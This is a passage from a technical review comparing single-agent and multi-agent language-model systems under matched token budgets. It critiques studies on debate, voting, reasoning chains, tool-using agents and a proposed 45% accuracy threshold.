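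A mixture can keep improving after a vote has leveled off, because its later layers generate new answers. This could help explain why the 16-call mixture was ahead, since the largest budget used by any method in Mirzaei's experiment was equivalent to about nine samples. It doesn't explain why a mixture with only four calls scored higher than the best vote.

Tuning and chance could probably explain the disagreement about debate. The mixture-of-agents result is harder to dismiss. The obvious next test is to run the four-call version through Mirzaei's procedure, with paired confidence intervals and a configuration fixed in advance.

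### Models that reason before answering

All four main comparisons used models that do not reason at length before giving a visible answer, which Wunderlich and colleagues name as a limitation of their study. The results may not carry over to current frontier models, for two reasons that have different implications.

Voting and debate may help newer models less, because their attempts often give the same answer, which leaves debating agents with no disagreement to discuss. Hu found this kind of agreement with Qwen3.6-35B on GPQA.

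But reading should take up relatively little of a reasoning model's window, because agents can share their visible answers without the reasoning behind them. In the worked example, the messages that each of the five agents reads take up 64% of its window. If a reasoning model has a 20,000-token window and its peers' answers are still 320 tokens long, the messages would take up only 11% of each agent's window in a group of eight. The collapse that Nguyen and colleagues observed would then be unlikely, though debate would still need to improve the agents' answers to beat a vote.

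## One reasoning chain against several agents sharing its token budget

Researchers can also use as a baseline a single model that spends its whole budget on one long chain of reasoning before it answers, instead of on many short attempts. Tran and Kiela tested whether several agents could make better use of the same number of reasoning tokens.

The models were Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two datasets whose questions require linking several facts. The MuSiQue set was limited to the 1,175 questions that link four facts. The prompts printed in the paper include no supporting documents, so the models apparently had to recall the facts from training.

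Five multi-agent designs divided the budget that the single chain had to itself. Two were the sequential design, in which agents carry out a plan step by step, and the ensemble, which is best-of-N with a model as the judge. The other three were:

- **Subtasks:** a planner writes independent subtasks, which agents solve at the same time.
- **Roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all work on the full question.
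- **Debate:** two agents answer, criticize each other's answers and improve them, and a judge picks one.

In debates and ensembles, the prompts told agents to output only their final answers, so the judge could not compare their reasoning. No design used a majority vote, although voting did better than letting the model pick an answer in most of the earlier experiments.

The table shows average accuracy over the eight combinations of model and question set:

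| Cap on reasoning tokens | Single chain | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
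| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single chain did best on average at every cap except the lowest, 100 tokens, where four of the five multi-agent designs beat it. Tran and Kiela discount the 100-token results because that is too few tokens for useful reasoning. The agents may also have avoided the cap by reasoning in their messages, which don't count toward it. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33.3% with a single chain and 46.2% with the sequential design, although the sequential design used slightly fewer reasoning tokens.

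With 1,000 tokens, the single chain beat all five multi-agent designs in seven of the eight combinations. With 10,000 tokens, at least one design beat it in six of the eight, by 0.2 to 3.0 points.

The published confidence intervals are hard to trust. A single chain with Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 41.9% on MuSiQue at the 5,000-token cap, with an interval of 41.0% to 42.5%. With 1,175 questions, the interval should extend about 2.8 points on either side of the score. At least one published interval doesn't contain its own score.

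The paper also counts the MuSiQue questions that only one of two systems answered correctly at the 1,000 cap, which allows a paired comparison. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single chain was right on 124 questions and only the sequential design on 72, a lead of 4.4 points for the single chain (95% interval about 2.1 to 6.7). With Qwen3, the counts were 96 and 60, a lead of 3.1 points (1.0 to 5.1). The single chain's lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in either case.

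The same analysis suggests why each system sometimes won. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the sequential agents considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single chain. On the 72 questions that only the agents answered correctly, the right answer appeared in their visible thoughts 42% of the time. It appeared in the single chain's thoughts on 9 of those questions (12.5%), but the chain gave a different final answer. The agents made the same mistake on 23 of the 124 questions (19%) that only the single chain answered correctly.

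### Equal caps and unequal spending

The clearest exception at a high budget is debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue. At the 5,000-token cap, debate scored 47.0% and the single chain 41.9%. But by Google's count, debate used 4,644 reasoning tokens, while the single chain stopped at 1,526, far below the cap. With the longer prompt that encourages more reasoning, the single chain scored 45.5% with 2,260 tokens, closing most of the gap with about half of debate's tokens.

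With DeepSeek, the single chain used fewer tokens and scored higher than the multi-agent designs. At the 10,000-token cap, it scored 41.7% on MuSiQue with 724 tokens, while debate, the best multi-agent design, scored 36.0% with 2,506.

Tran and Kiela report the tokens used at every cap, so the systems can be compared at similar token use instead. The table covers the six cases in which a multi-agent design led at the 10,000 cap. The last column gives the same design's result at the lowest cap where it used at least as many tokens as the single chain did. Average reasoning tokens are in parentheses.

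| Model and questions | Single chain, 10,000 cap | Leading design | Leading design, 10,000 cap | Leading design, similar spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, FRAMES | 26.3% (1,307) | Roles | 27.1% (4,850) | 25.6% (1,934) |
| DeepSeek, FRAMES | 45.6% (960) | Ensemble | 45.8% (3,163) | 41.9% (999) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FRAMES | 54.7% (1,267) | Debate | 56.4% (3,193) | 52.7% (1,580) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, FRAMES | 69.2% (1,210) | Ensemble | 71.9% (4,543) | 55.8% (1,426) |
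| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MuSiQue | 33.8% (1,687) | Debate | 35.4% (4,390) | 34.9% (1,732) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MuSiQue | 42.8% (1,522) | Debate | 45.8% (6,615) | 44.8% (1,777) |

In the four FRAMES cases, the multi-agent systems go from leading to trailing. On MuSiQue, debate stays ahead of the single chain with the shorter prompt for both Gemini models. The single chain with the longer prompt does about as well as debate or better, scoring 36.9% with 1,443 tokens for Flash and 44.9% with 1,986 tokens for Pro.

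Token use may not fully explain debate's success with Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the 1,000-token cap, debate scored 44.4%, higher than the plain single chain at any cap, with only 661 reported tokens. However, outsiders can't check Google's counts, and here the visible thoughts came to about 760 tokens, more than the reported total.

These results support using a single chain by default for questions of this kind when reasoning tokens are limited. Debate or an ensemble might score a point or two higher with three or four times as many tokens. The single chain's advantage may also be smaller with newer models. Without a token cap, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.1% on MuSiQue with a single chain and 48.9% with the sequential design.

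### The data-processing argument

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single chain to do better. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single model's context, and M the messages the agents pass to one another.

1. The agents produce M from C, possibly with some randomness, so M can depend on Y only through C.
2. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing C cannot add information about Y. If I(Y; C) is the amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y, then I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).
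3. Anyone who has C can also generate M from it and apply whatever rule they would have used to guess Y from M. The lowest possible error rate given C is therefore no higher than the lowest possible error rate given M:

$$P_e(C)\le P_e(M)$$

For example, suppose the context identifies the correct one of four equally likely answers, but a message only narrows them down to two. An ideal predictor is always right if it sees the context, but is right only half the time if it sees just the message.

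The theorem is correct, but it concerns ideal predictors with unlimited computation. A real model can have all the information it needs and still fail. For example, a question asking for the product of two 20-digit numbers fully determines the answer, so an ideal predictor needs no intermediate steps. A language model may need to write out the partial products, even though they add no information about the answer.

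The inequality would also imply that a single chain gains nothing from reasoning, since the model generates its reasoning from the question. It doesn't account for the benefit of computation, so we can't use it to predict whether one chain or five agents will make better use of 1,000 tokens.

The first step also doesn't describe the experiment very well, because the agents write their messages in separate calls, so the single model never sees the reasoning behind them. The theorem better fits the choice between showing a final agent everything the others wrote and showing it only their summaries. It doesn't cover agents that run tests or search the web, because their messages can contain information that C lacks.

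Tran and Kiela limit their claim to models that use their context perfectly. They predict that multi-agent systems can catch up when a model has trouble using its context.

### Corrupting the reasoning

To test this prediction, they had Qwen3 reason about the MuSiQue questions in at most 1,000 tokens. A program then damaged the reasoning text, and the model had to answer from what was left.

| Damage to the reasoning | Single chain | Sequential |
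|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% of tokens replaced with random ones | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% replaced | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% replaced | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 30% of words masked | 23.4% | 22.1% |
| 50% masked | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| 70% masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 70% of words deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The sequential design pulled ahead of the single chain by 2.5 points when the program replaced 70% of the text and by 1.1 points when it masked 70%, but not when it deleted 70% or added irrelevant sentences. If the two systems disagreed about as often as they did on undamaged text, the margin of error is about 2.1 points, so the lead under masking could easily be chance, while the lead under replacement probably isn't.

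Tran and Kiela suggest that a structured series of steps helps agents filter out misleading text. But the sequential design's accuracy fell only from 22.9% to 22.5% when 70% of the tokens were replaced. It had also scored 22.0% with a cap of 100 tokens, so it seems to have depended little on the reasoning that the program damaged. The program left alone the messages in which agents passed results to one another. The single chain had no such messages to fall back on, so the reversal may be due to which text the program damaged.

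### Tasks that outgrow one call

Ten thousand tokens fit easily in one call, so these experiments are weak evidence about work that takes millions. The plain single chain used even fewer, never averaging more than 1,687 reasoning tokens, while gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, has a context window of 131,072 tokens.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, treat Tran and Kiela's result as the special case in which a model's accuracy doesn't fall as its context grows. They model a task as a series of L steps, all of which must succeed. They define the loss of a step that fails with probability ε as −ln(1 − ε), so the losses add up to the negative logarithm of the probability that the whole task succeeds.

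Suppose the loss rises by λ for every token of context, and each step adds k tokens. A single agent keeps the full history, so its loss increases with every step. The alternative is to give each step to a new agent, which reads only the task and a summary of s tokens. Each handoff adds a loss of h, because a summary can omit something important. At step t, the single agent's extra loss compared with a new agent is λ[k(t − 1) − s]. Adding this up over all the steps after the first and comparing it with the cost of the handoffs shows that new agents do better when

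$$L>\frac{2(h+\lambda s)}{\lambda k}$$

With illustrative values of k = 400, s = 300, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02, the right side is 21.5. One agent is therefore the better choice for tasks of up to 21 steps, and a series of new agents is better for longer ones. If λ is zero, the single agent always does at least as well.

Anchan and Sen tested the theory by having gpt-oss-20b keep a running balance through a long list of transactions, some of which reversed earlier ones. The single agent processed the whole list in one conversation. In the multi-agent system, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note for the next. Both had the same token limit per transaction, but the notes were extra. There were 100 lists of each length:

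| Transactions | Single agent, correct final balance | Several agents, correct final balance | Single agent, tokens generated | Several agents, tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% | 806 | 1,611 |
| 50 | 4% | 18% | 2,873 | 4,797 |
| 100 | 0% | 10% | 10,046 | 10,195 |

With 100 transactions, the two systems generated almost the same number of tokens, but the single agent read ten times as many (2 million versus 200,000). This is good evidence that dividing a task can help on an equal budget. The benefit appeared far below a million tokens of context, as the longest conversations held about 40,000. The single agent's error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000.

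The model is small and ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so a stronger model might handle much longer lists. The single agent hit the token limit in 5.1% of its calls, compared with 0.13% for the multi-agent system, though the multi-agent system still led on lists where neither hit the limit. The predicted crossover was at 10 transactions, but the shortest list had 20, so the experiment did not test whether the single agent wins on short lists.

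A single agent can also get this benefit by periodically clearing its context. Anchan and Sen, discussing tasks with independent branches, note that such an agent can count as a divided system in their model. A single model that wrote itself the same notes and started a new conversation every five transactions would be one example.

A long context doesn't always cause mistakes. In an earlier test, the researchers put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before short arithmetic problems. The same model got about 6% of the answers wrong with the longest text and 5.5% with none. But with the longest text, it left out the required answer line 25.5% of the time, and a system that reads that line automatically would count those responses as failures.

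Some providers also cap the reasoning in a single call, so more reasoning requires several calls. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to do this on AIME 2024 mathematics problems. In one, the model repeatedly revised its own solution. In the other, it wrote several drafts in parallel, reduced them to a short set of notes or selected solutions, and used these to write new drafts.

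The parallel method looks much better if the budget includes only the calls that lead to the final answer. With 49,000 tokens counted this way, o3-mini scored 76.9% with one long chain, 81.5% with repeated revision and 86.7% with parallel drafts. When discarded drafts also counted and each method used 442,000 tokens in total, parallel drafts and repeated revision scored nearly the same, at 90.6% and 90.4%. The parallel method would probably still have been faster, because the sequence of calls leading to its answer used only 172,000 tokens.

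### When large groups improve or collapse

Nguyen and colleagues' theory of debate covers small groups whose members read one another's answers. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) ask when a much larger group can beat one agent that gets the group's whole budget. They prove that with unlimited context windows, an agent reading every answer would gain nothing from a hierarchy of summaries, which is the data-processing argument again. But a window of W tokens holds at most W/m messages of m tokens, so a large group needs intermediate levels of summaries.

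In the main model, every question has two possible answers. An agent's bias, μ, measures how much better it does than guessing, and its chance of being right is (1 + μ)/2. A bias of 0.05 means 52.5% accuracy. Agents vote in groups of b, an odd number, and each group's majority answer becomes one vote in a group of b at the next level. This continues until one answer is left.

Two things limit the benefit of voting. Messages can be misunderstood, which multiplies the bias by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Agents can also make the same mistakes, so with probability ρ everyone in a group votes the same way. As long as the bias is small, each level multiplies it by about

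$$\alpha=\gamma\left[\rho+(1-\rho)\,\frac{b}{2^{b-1}}\binom{b-1}{(b-1)/2}\right]$$

For groups of five, the product of the fraction and the binomial coefficient is 1.875. If α is 1 or less, voting doesn't make up for the loss in communication, and accuracy falls towards guessing as the number of levels grows. If α is above 1, accuracy improves with each level until it reaches a ceiling. With groups of five and γ = 0.6, α crosses 1 at ρ ≈ 0.24, so near that point a small increase in shared errors can turn a group that improves into one that collapses.

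A group that improves may still be a poor use of the budget. Liu and colleagues assume that giving one agent x times as much computation multiplies its bias by x^β, while a hierarchy of N agents multiplies it by about N^s, where s = ln α / ln b. Before reaching its ceiling, the group can outperform a single agent with the same budget only if s is greater than β and the budget is large enough to cover the messages.

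Suppose b = 5, γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2. Then α is 1.53 and s is 0.26. Two levels of voting among 25 agents with a bias of 0.05 raise accuracy from 52.5% to about 55.9%. One agent with 25 times the computation would reach 54.8% if β were 0.2 and 56.6% if it were 0.3. The group is more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second, before counting the computation its messages use. In this model s cannot exceed 0.5, so a group has no such advantage if β is 0.5 or more.

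Liu and colleagues checked the point of collapse in simulations that use their theory's assumptions. They did not measure β, γ or ρ for any language model, so the theory can't yet predict which real systems will improve.

It does suggest why the multi-agent designs caught up at Tran and Kiela's higher caps. Once a single chain stops improving, β is close to zero, and even slow gains from adding agents can be worthwhile. But the group's ceiling also has to be higher than the single chain's. With DeepSeek on MuSiQue, the single chain leveled off at about 42% and debate at about 36%.

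Anchan and Sen derive a similar condition for majority voting. With a large enough budget, voting beats one longer chain if the attempts agree on a mistake less often than the chain would fail with unlimited thinking. In one of their examples, a single attempt fails 16% of the time and a chain with unlimited thinking would still fail 8% of the time. Voting then beats the longer chain if the correlation between the attempts' failures is below about 0.5.

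## Tool-using agents over many turns

Each time an agent with tools retries a task, it has to repeat its searches, read the results and resend a history that grows with every turn. Another attempt therefore uses much more compute than another answer from memory. Compute use also varies more between tasks, because an agent may finish one task after a single search and make dozens of calls on the next.

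An agent's attempts can change the environment. If it cancels the wrong flight, a second attempt starts from a different situation. Benchmarks can restore the database between attempts, but an airline can't always undo a mistake. Repeated sampling is therefore most practical when an agent only reads, as in web research, or works on a copy, as in programming.

### Five versions of one search agent

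Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, compared five versions of ReAct, an agent that repeatedly writes a thought, uses a tool and reads the result:

- The plain agent runs once, with at most seven tool steps.
- Revision adds a call that rereads the record of the run and can rewrite the answer, without using any tools.
- Majority voting runs the agent three times. On HotPotQA, an extra call groups answers that mean the same thing.
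- Synthesis also runs the agent three times, but a final call reads all three records and writes the answer.
- Reflexion runs the agent up to seven times, with a critique and a new plan between runs. It stops when an answer matches the reference.

All five used Gemini 2.5 Flash. On HotPotQA and on FEVER, where the agent decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it, the tools were for searching Wikipedia. On GSM8K, the tool was a calculator. These are averages over three repetitions, with 500 tasks each for the first two benchmarks and 1,015 for GSM8K:

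| Benchmark | Version | Accuracy | Tokens per task | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Plain | 38.3% | 9,162 | 23,974 |
| HotPotQA | Revision | 39.2% | 12,399 | 31,716 |
| HotPotQA | Majority vote | 44.4% | 27,846 | 63,098 |
| HotPotQA | Synthesis | 42.8% | 35,398 | 83,453 |
| HotPotQA | Reflexion | 46.0% | 46,567 | 101,310 |
| FEVER | Plain | 62.2% | 3,508 | 5,676 |
| FEVER | Revision | 63.7% | 5,996 | 9,455 |
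| FEVER | Majority vote | 63.3% | 10,752 | 17,129 |
| FEVER | Synthesis | 66.7% | 15,037 | 22,550 |
| FEVER | Reflexion | 78.4% | 18,715 | 23,972 |
| GSM8K | Plain | 75.7% | 3,720 | 4,914 |
| GSM8K | Revision | 85.9% | 4,752 | 5,531 |
| GSM8K | Majority vote | 79.2% | 11,434 | 14,443 |
| GSM8K | Synthesis | 87.7% | 13,945 | 15,909 |
| GSM8K | Reflexion | 84.7% | 5,676 | 6,702 |

The plain agent used the fewest tokens per correct answer on every benchmark. That average doesn't show how many extra tokens the other methods used for each additional correct answer. On GSM8K, revision used about 10,000 and synthesis about 85,000. On HotPotQA, voting used about 300,000 and synthesis about 600,000.

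Simhadri argues that repeated runs help more when the errors are in the reasoning, because agents that search the same sources tend to find the same evidence and make the same mistakes. The results for synthesis and revision fit this explanation, with gains of 12.0 and 10.2 points on GSM8K but at most 4.5 on the other benchmarks. The results for voting don't fit, since it gained more on HotPotQA (6.1 points) than on GSM8K (3.5). Voting tripled the tokens on both.

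The GSM8K gains may also come partly from fixing problems that the agent's own software caused. Mirzaei's 7B model, which is much weaker than Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 92.7% on GSM8K with a vote over eight answers and no tools. The plain agent scored only 75.7%, which suggests that the ReAct loop was losing answers the model could otherwise have given. An additional call may recover some of them.

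Reflexion's scores are not comparable with the others because it stops once its answer matches the reference. FEVER has only three labels, so seven random guesses would include the right one 94% of the time. On HotPotQA, Reflexion led majority voting by only 1.6 points, within the variation between repetitions, and used 67% more tokens. A deployed version would have to decide when to stop without the reference answer, and Simhadri expects it to be less accurate and use more tokens. The tasks on which Reflexion used the most tokens were almost always ones it still got wrong after all seven attempts.

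Simhadri also plotted accuracy against a total token budget, but calculated the curves after the runs. For each version, a program sorted the tasks from fewest to most tokens used, included as many as the budget allowed and computed the accuracy on those. Suppose an agent solves five tasks using 2,000 tokens each and fails at five others after using 20,000 tokens each. For a budget of 10,000 tokens, the curve shows 100% accuracy because it leaves out every failure. A real system couldn't sort tasks this way, because their token counts aren't known in advance. Half the time it would start with a 20,000-token task and use the whole budget without finishing. Simhadri describes the curves as summaries rather than policies that an agent could follow.

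### The 45% rule

Kim, Gu and colleagues tried to predict when several agents will do better than one. They described this work in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which they later revised and published as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). They tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with one single-agent design and four multi-agent designs, making 260 configurations in total. In the independent design, agents work separately and the system joins their outputs. In the centralized design, an orchestrator divides up the task and checks the results. In the decentralized design, agents debate until they agree. The hybrid design adds messages between workers to the centralized design.

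The table shows average success rates for the single agent and two of the multi-agent designs. The rounded figures are calculated from published percentage changes.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | 55% | 63.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 21% | 31.9% |
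| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 56% | 62.1% |

The decentralized design scored highest on BrowseComp-Plus (34.7%) and WorkBench (66.4%). Every multi-agent design scored far below the single agent on PlanCraft.

Kim and colleagues attribute the extremes to whether a task divides naturally. In a financial research task, one agent can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations. In PlanCraft, making a wall requires looking up the recipe, moving the materials and then crafting the item. The centralized system assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

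The independent design joins the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so one agent's mistakes can go straight into the final answer. Its losses are therefore not evidence against repeated sampling. None of the five designs was a majority vote or best-of-N.

The budgets may also have been unequal. Kim and colleagues report matching total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial, but the single agent took 7.2 turns on average and the centralized system took 27.7. Their figures for successes per thousand tokens also imply that the centralized system used about three times as many tokens. Extra computation may therefore explain some of the gain on Finance Agent, though it can't explain the losses on PlanCraft.

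The 45% rule comes from a regression that predicts a system's score from its model, its design and the task. Let z be the single agent's score on the task, measured in standard deviations above the average. Two terms of the regression determine whether adding agents helps:

$$\text{effect of more agents}\;\propto\;0.040-0.236\,z$$

The regression predicts that adding agents will raise the score when single-agent accuracy is below about 45% (z = 0.17) and lower it when accuracy is above that.

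The data don't determine this crossing point precisely. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second coefficient were exact, the crossing could be from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The second coefficient is also no longer significant when the analysis accounts for the 260 configurations coming from only six benchmarks. Yang and Shi note that Kim and colleagues present the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal law.

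The single agent scored almost the same on Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, but the centralized design scored 28 points higher than the single agent on Finance Agent and 7 points lower on Terminal-Bench. Whether the work can be divided seems to predict the effect of the centralized design better than the single agent's score does.

### Comparing one agent with the best of four designs

Kim and colleagues tested their rule on 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with 20 tasks in each. In 15 of them, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four multi-agent designs would beat the single agent. This comparison favors the multi-agent designs, because the best of four scores is more likely to be high by luck than a single score.

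Suppose all five systems would solve 40% of tasks in the long run. With 20 tasks, each measured score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6}{20}}=0.11$$

or 11 points. The highest of four independent scores is on average 1.03 standard errors above the true value, so the best multi-agent design will seem to beat the single agent by about 11 points. Leaving ties aside, each of the five systems is equally likely to come first. Chance alone will therefore produce a multi-agent "gain" 80% of the time. Using the same tasks for every system makes the average gain smaller, because all the scores tend to rise and fall together, but it doesn't change the 80%.

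Below 45%, the rule predicts a gain, which choosing the best of four would usually produce anyway. Above 45%, it predicts a loss even though that choice favors the multi-agent side, so correct predictions there are better evidence. Yang and Shi simulated validations of this size and got 15 correct predictions out of 16 in 4% of simulations with a real effect and 1% of those without one. The result therefore only moderately favors a real effect.

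Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the best design on one set of tasks and testing it on another. They could also let the single agent choose among four variants of its own.

### A negative slope without any effect

A researcher might test whether coordination helps weak agents more than strong ones by plotting the multi-agent system's gain against the single agent's score and fitting a line. The line will tend to slope downwards even if coordination has no effect, because the gain is calculated by subtracting the single agent's score. If bad luck lowers that score by 10 points, the agent looks 10 points weaker and the gain looks 10 points larger.

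Suppose two models have true success rates of 40% and 60%, and the multi-agent system is exactly as good as the single agent with both. For simplicity, assume that we measure the multi-agent system perfectly, while the single agent's score is equally likely to come out 10 points too low or too high:

| True success rate | Single agent, measured | Multi-agent, measured | Apparent gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
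| 40% | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| 40% | 50% | 40% | −10 |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 60% | 70% | 60% | −10 |

The best-fitting line through these four points has a slope of −0.5 and crosses zero at 50%. Coordination therefore appears to help below 50% and hurt above it, even though the two systems are identical.

Yang and Shi give the general formula. Let β be the true slope and λ the share of the variance in measured baselines that comes from real differences between them. With many data points, the fitted slope approaches

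$$\lambda\beta-(1-\lambda)$$

In the example, the true rates and the errors each have a variance of 100, so λ is 0.5 and the slope is −0.5 when β is zero. If each score is based on 20 tasks, and true success rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, λ is about 0.8 and the fitted slope would be about −0.2 even with no effect.

To remedy this, Yang and Shi measure the model's ability by its single-agent scores on other kinds of task, whose random errors are unrelated to the gain. The expected slope is then λβ, with λ recalculated for the new measure. Noise can still make a real slope look flatter, but it no longer creates a false one. In their simulations with no true relationship, the fitted line had a significant negative slope 20% of the time when they used each system's own baseline and 7% of the time when they used scores from other tasks.

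Kim and colleagues' regression predicts scores rather than gains, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. But the single agent's score is a predictor and, for the single-agent configurations, also the outcome, so noise in that score could still make additional agents look less useful at high baselines.

### Testing the rule in customer service

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer while following a company's written policy. The company is an airline, a retailer or a telecom provider. The telecom customers can also change settings on their own devices.

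In the multi-agent system, an orchestrator plans and talks to the customer, a database agent makes all the tool calls, and a policy advisor answers questions about the rules. Yang and Shi chose this centralized design because the other designs don't suit a conversation. Independent agents, for example, would need to talk to the customer separately. These agents shared one token budget per conversation, while the single agent had no limit.

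The experiments took about 7,950 conversations. Thirteen combinations of model and company passed the checks for mechanical faults, such as too many truncated calls. Each cell shows the single agent's success rate followed by the multi-agent system's:

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 42.7% → 45.3% | 68.0% → 44.7% | 32.7% → 19.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74.7% → 58.0% | 76.0% → 48.0% | 77.3% → 66.0% |
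| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.7% → 62.7% | 77.3% → 41.3% | 34.0% → 12.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% → 55.3% | 80.0% → 25.3% | 91.3% → 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | – | – | 94.7% → 23.3% |

The multi-agent system did significantly worse in 12 of the 13 combinations and about equally well in the other. Excluding the Qwen model, the weighted mean difference was −28 points (95% interval −44 to −12). The 45% rule was right in all ten combinations where the single agent was clearly above 45%, but wrong in both where it was clearly below. Always predicting a single-agent win would have been right in all 12.

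Conversations that ran out of tokens account for 74% of the average loss. Yang and Shi removed the token limit for the three combinations at or below 45%. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on telecom tasks, the multi-agent system then matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens. With GPT-5 nano, it still lost by 10 points on telecom and tied on airline tasks. They didn't remove the limit for the stronger single agents, where the losses were largest. Gemini 3 Flash's 81-point loss on telecom, where 68% of conversations ran out of tokens, is therefore poor evidence of what the design could do with a larger budget.

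The multi-agent system also had a serious defect. Only the database agent could see the tool schemas, which list the tools and their arguments, so the orchestrator had to guess both. Yang and Shi had planned to require that the database agent execute at least 90% of the orchestrator's data-changing orders exactly as written, but it did so for only 25%. It corrected another 13% that named nonexistent tools and 19% that had the wrong argument names, and it refused or diverted 41%. In a small trial where the orchestrator could see the schemas, the share executed as written rose to 72% (13 of 18 orders). Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with this fix.

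In a further experiment, a single agent followed a similar plan-and-review procedure with the same budget as the multi-agent system. On telecom tasks, it scored 36.0% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, three times the multi-agent system's score, and 27.3% with GPT-5 nano, 8 points higher than the multi-agent system. Because this single agent could see the schemas, the difference could come from dividing the work or from hiding the schemas. The plan-and-review agent used about five times as many tokens as the ordinary single agent without a detectable gain.

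With the policy advisor, the rate of conversations with improper changes to the database fell only from 2.8% to 2.2%, a difference well within chance. Failures to make a required change roughly doubled.

One result did favor the multi-agent system. In the main experiment, where GPT-5.2 played the customer, the multi-agent system with GPT-5 nano beat the single agent by 2.7 points on airline tasks. When Yang and Shi used GPT-4.1 as the customer instead, the lead grew to 10.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 19.3), though that increase could be due to chance. With the two Gemini models, the multi-agent system still lost by 19 and 29 points with the new customer. Yang and Shi also cite work by Seshadri and colleagues in which changing only the simulated customer moved an agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. A gain of a few points may therefore depend on which model plays the customer.

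These results are good evidence against using this system for customer service, but weaker evidence against the 45% rule, because they test one flawed design and include only two combinations clearly below 45%. The two models in those combinations averaged 78.0% and 55.3% on the other companies' tasks, so they were not especially weak. With this measure of ability, the slope of the gain was −0.41, with an interval from −1.51 to 0.68. The gain from coordination could therefore shrink sharply as models improve, or not shrink at all.

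### Spending more on parallel research

Web research suits several agents better, because many searches don't depend on one another. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal set of research tasks. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

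Anthropic attributes the advantage of multi-agent systems mainly to the larger number of tokens they can use on a problem. According to the summary *Parallel Subagents Unlock Research Scale*, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance in Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. The summary also reports that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many.

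On those averages, a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, so the 90.2% gain doesn't show that dividing the work is a better use of the same budget. But a single agent may be unable to use a larger budget well if its context window fills up or it stops searching too soon. A multi-agent system that can use the larger budget may be worth the cost to a buyer even if it uses tokens less efficiently. To measure the effect of the design, an experimenter would need to compare the multi-agent system with a baseline given the same number of tokens, either several independent agents whose findings are merged or one agent that saves notes and clears its context.

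ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* adds that the approach works less well when parts of a task depend closely on one another, as in coding. This matches the contrast Kim and colleagues found between financial research and crafting.

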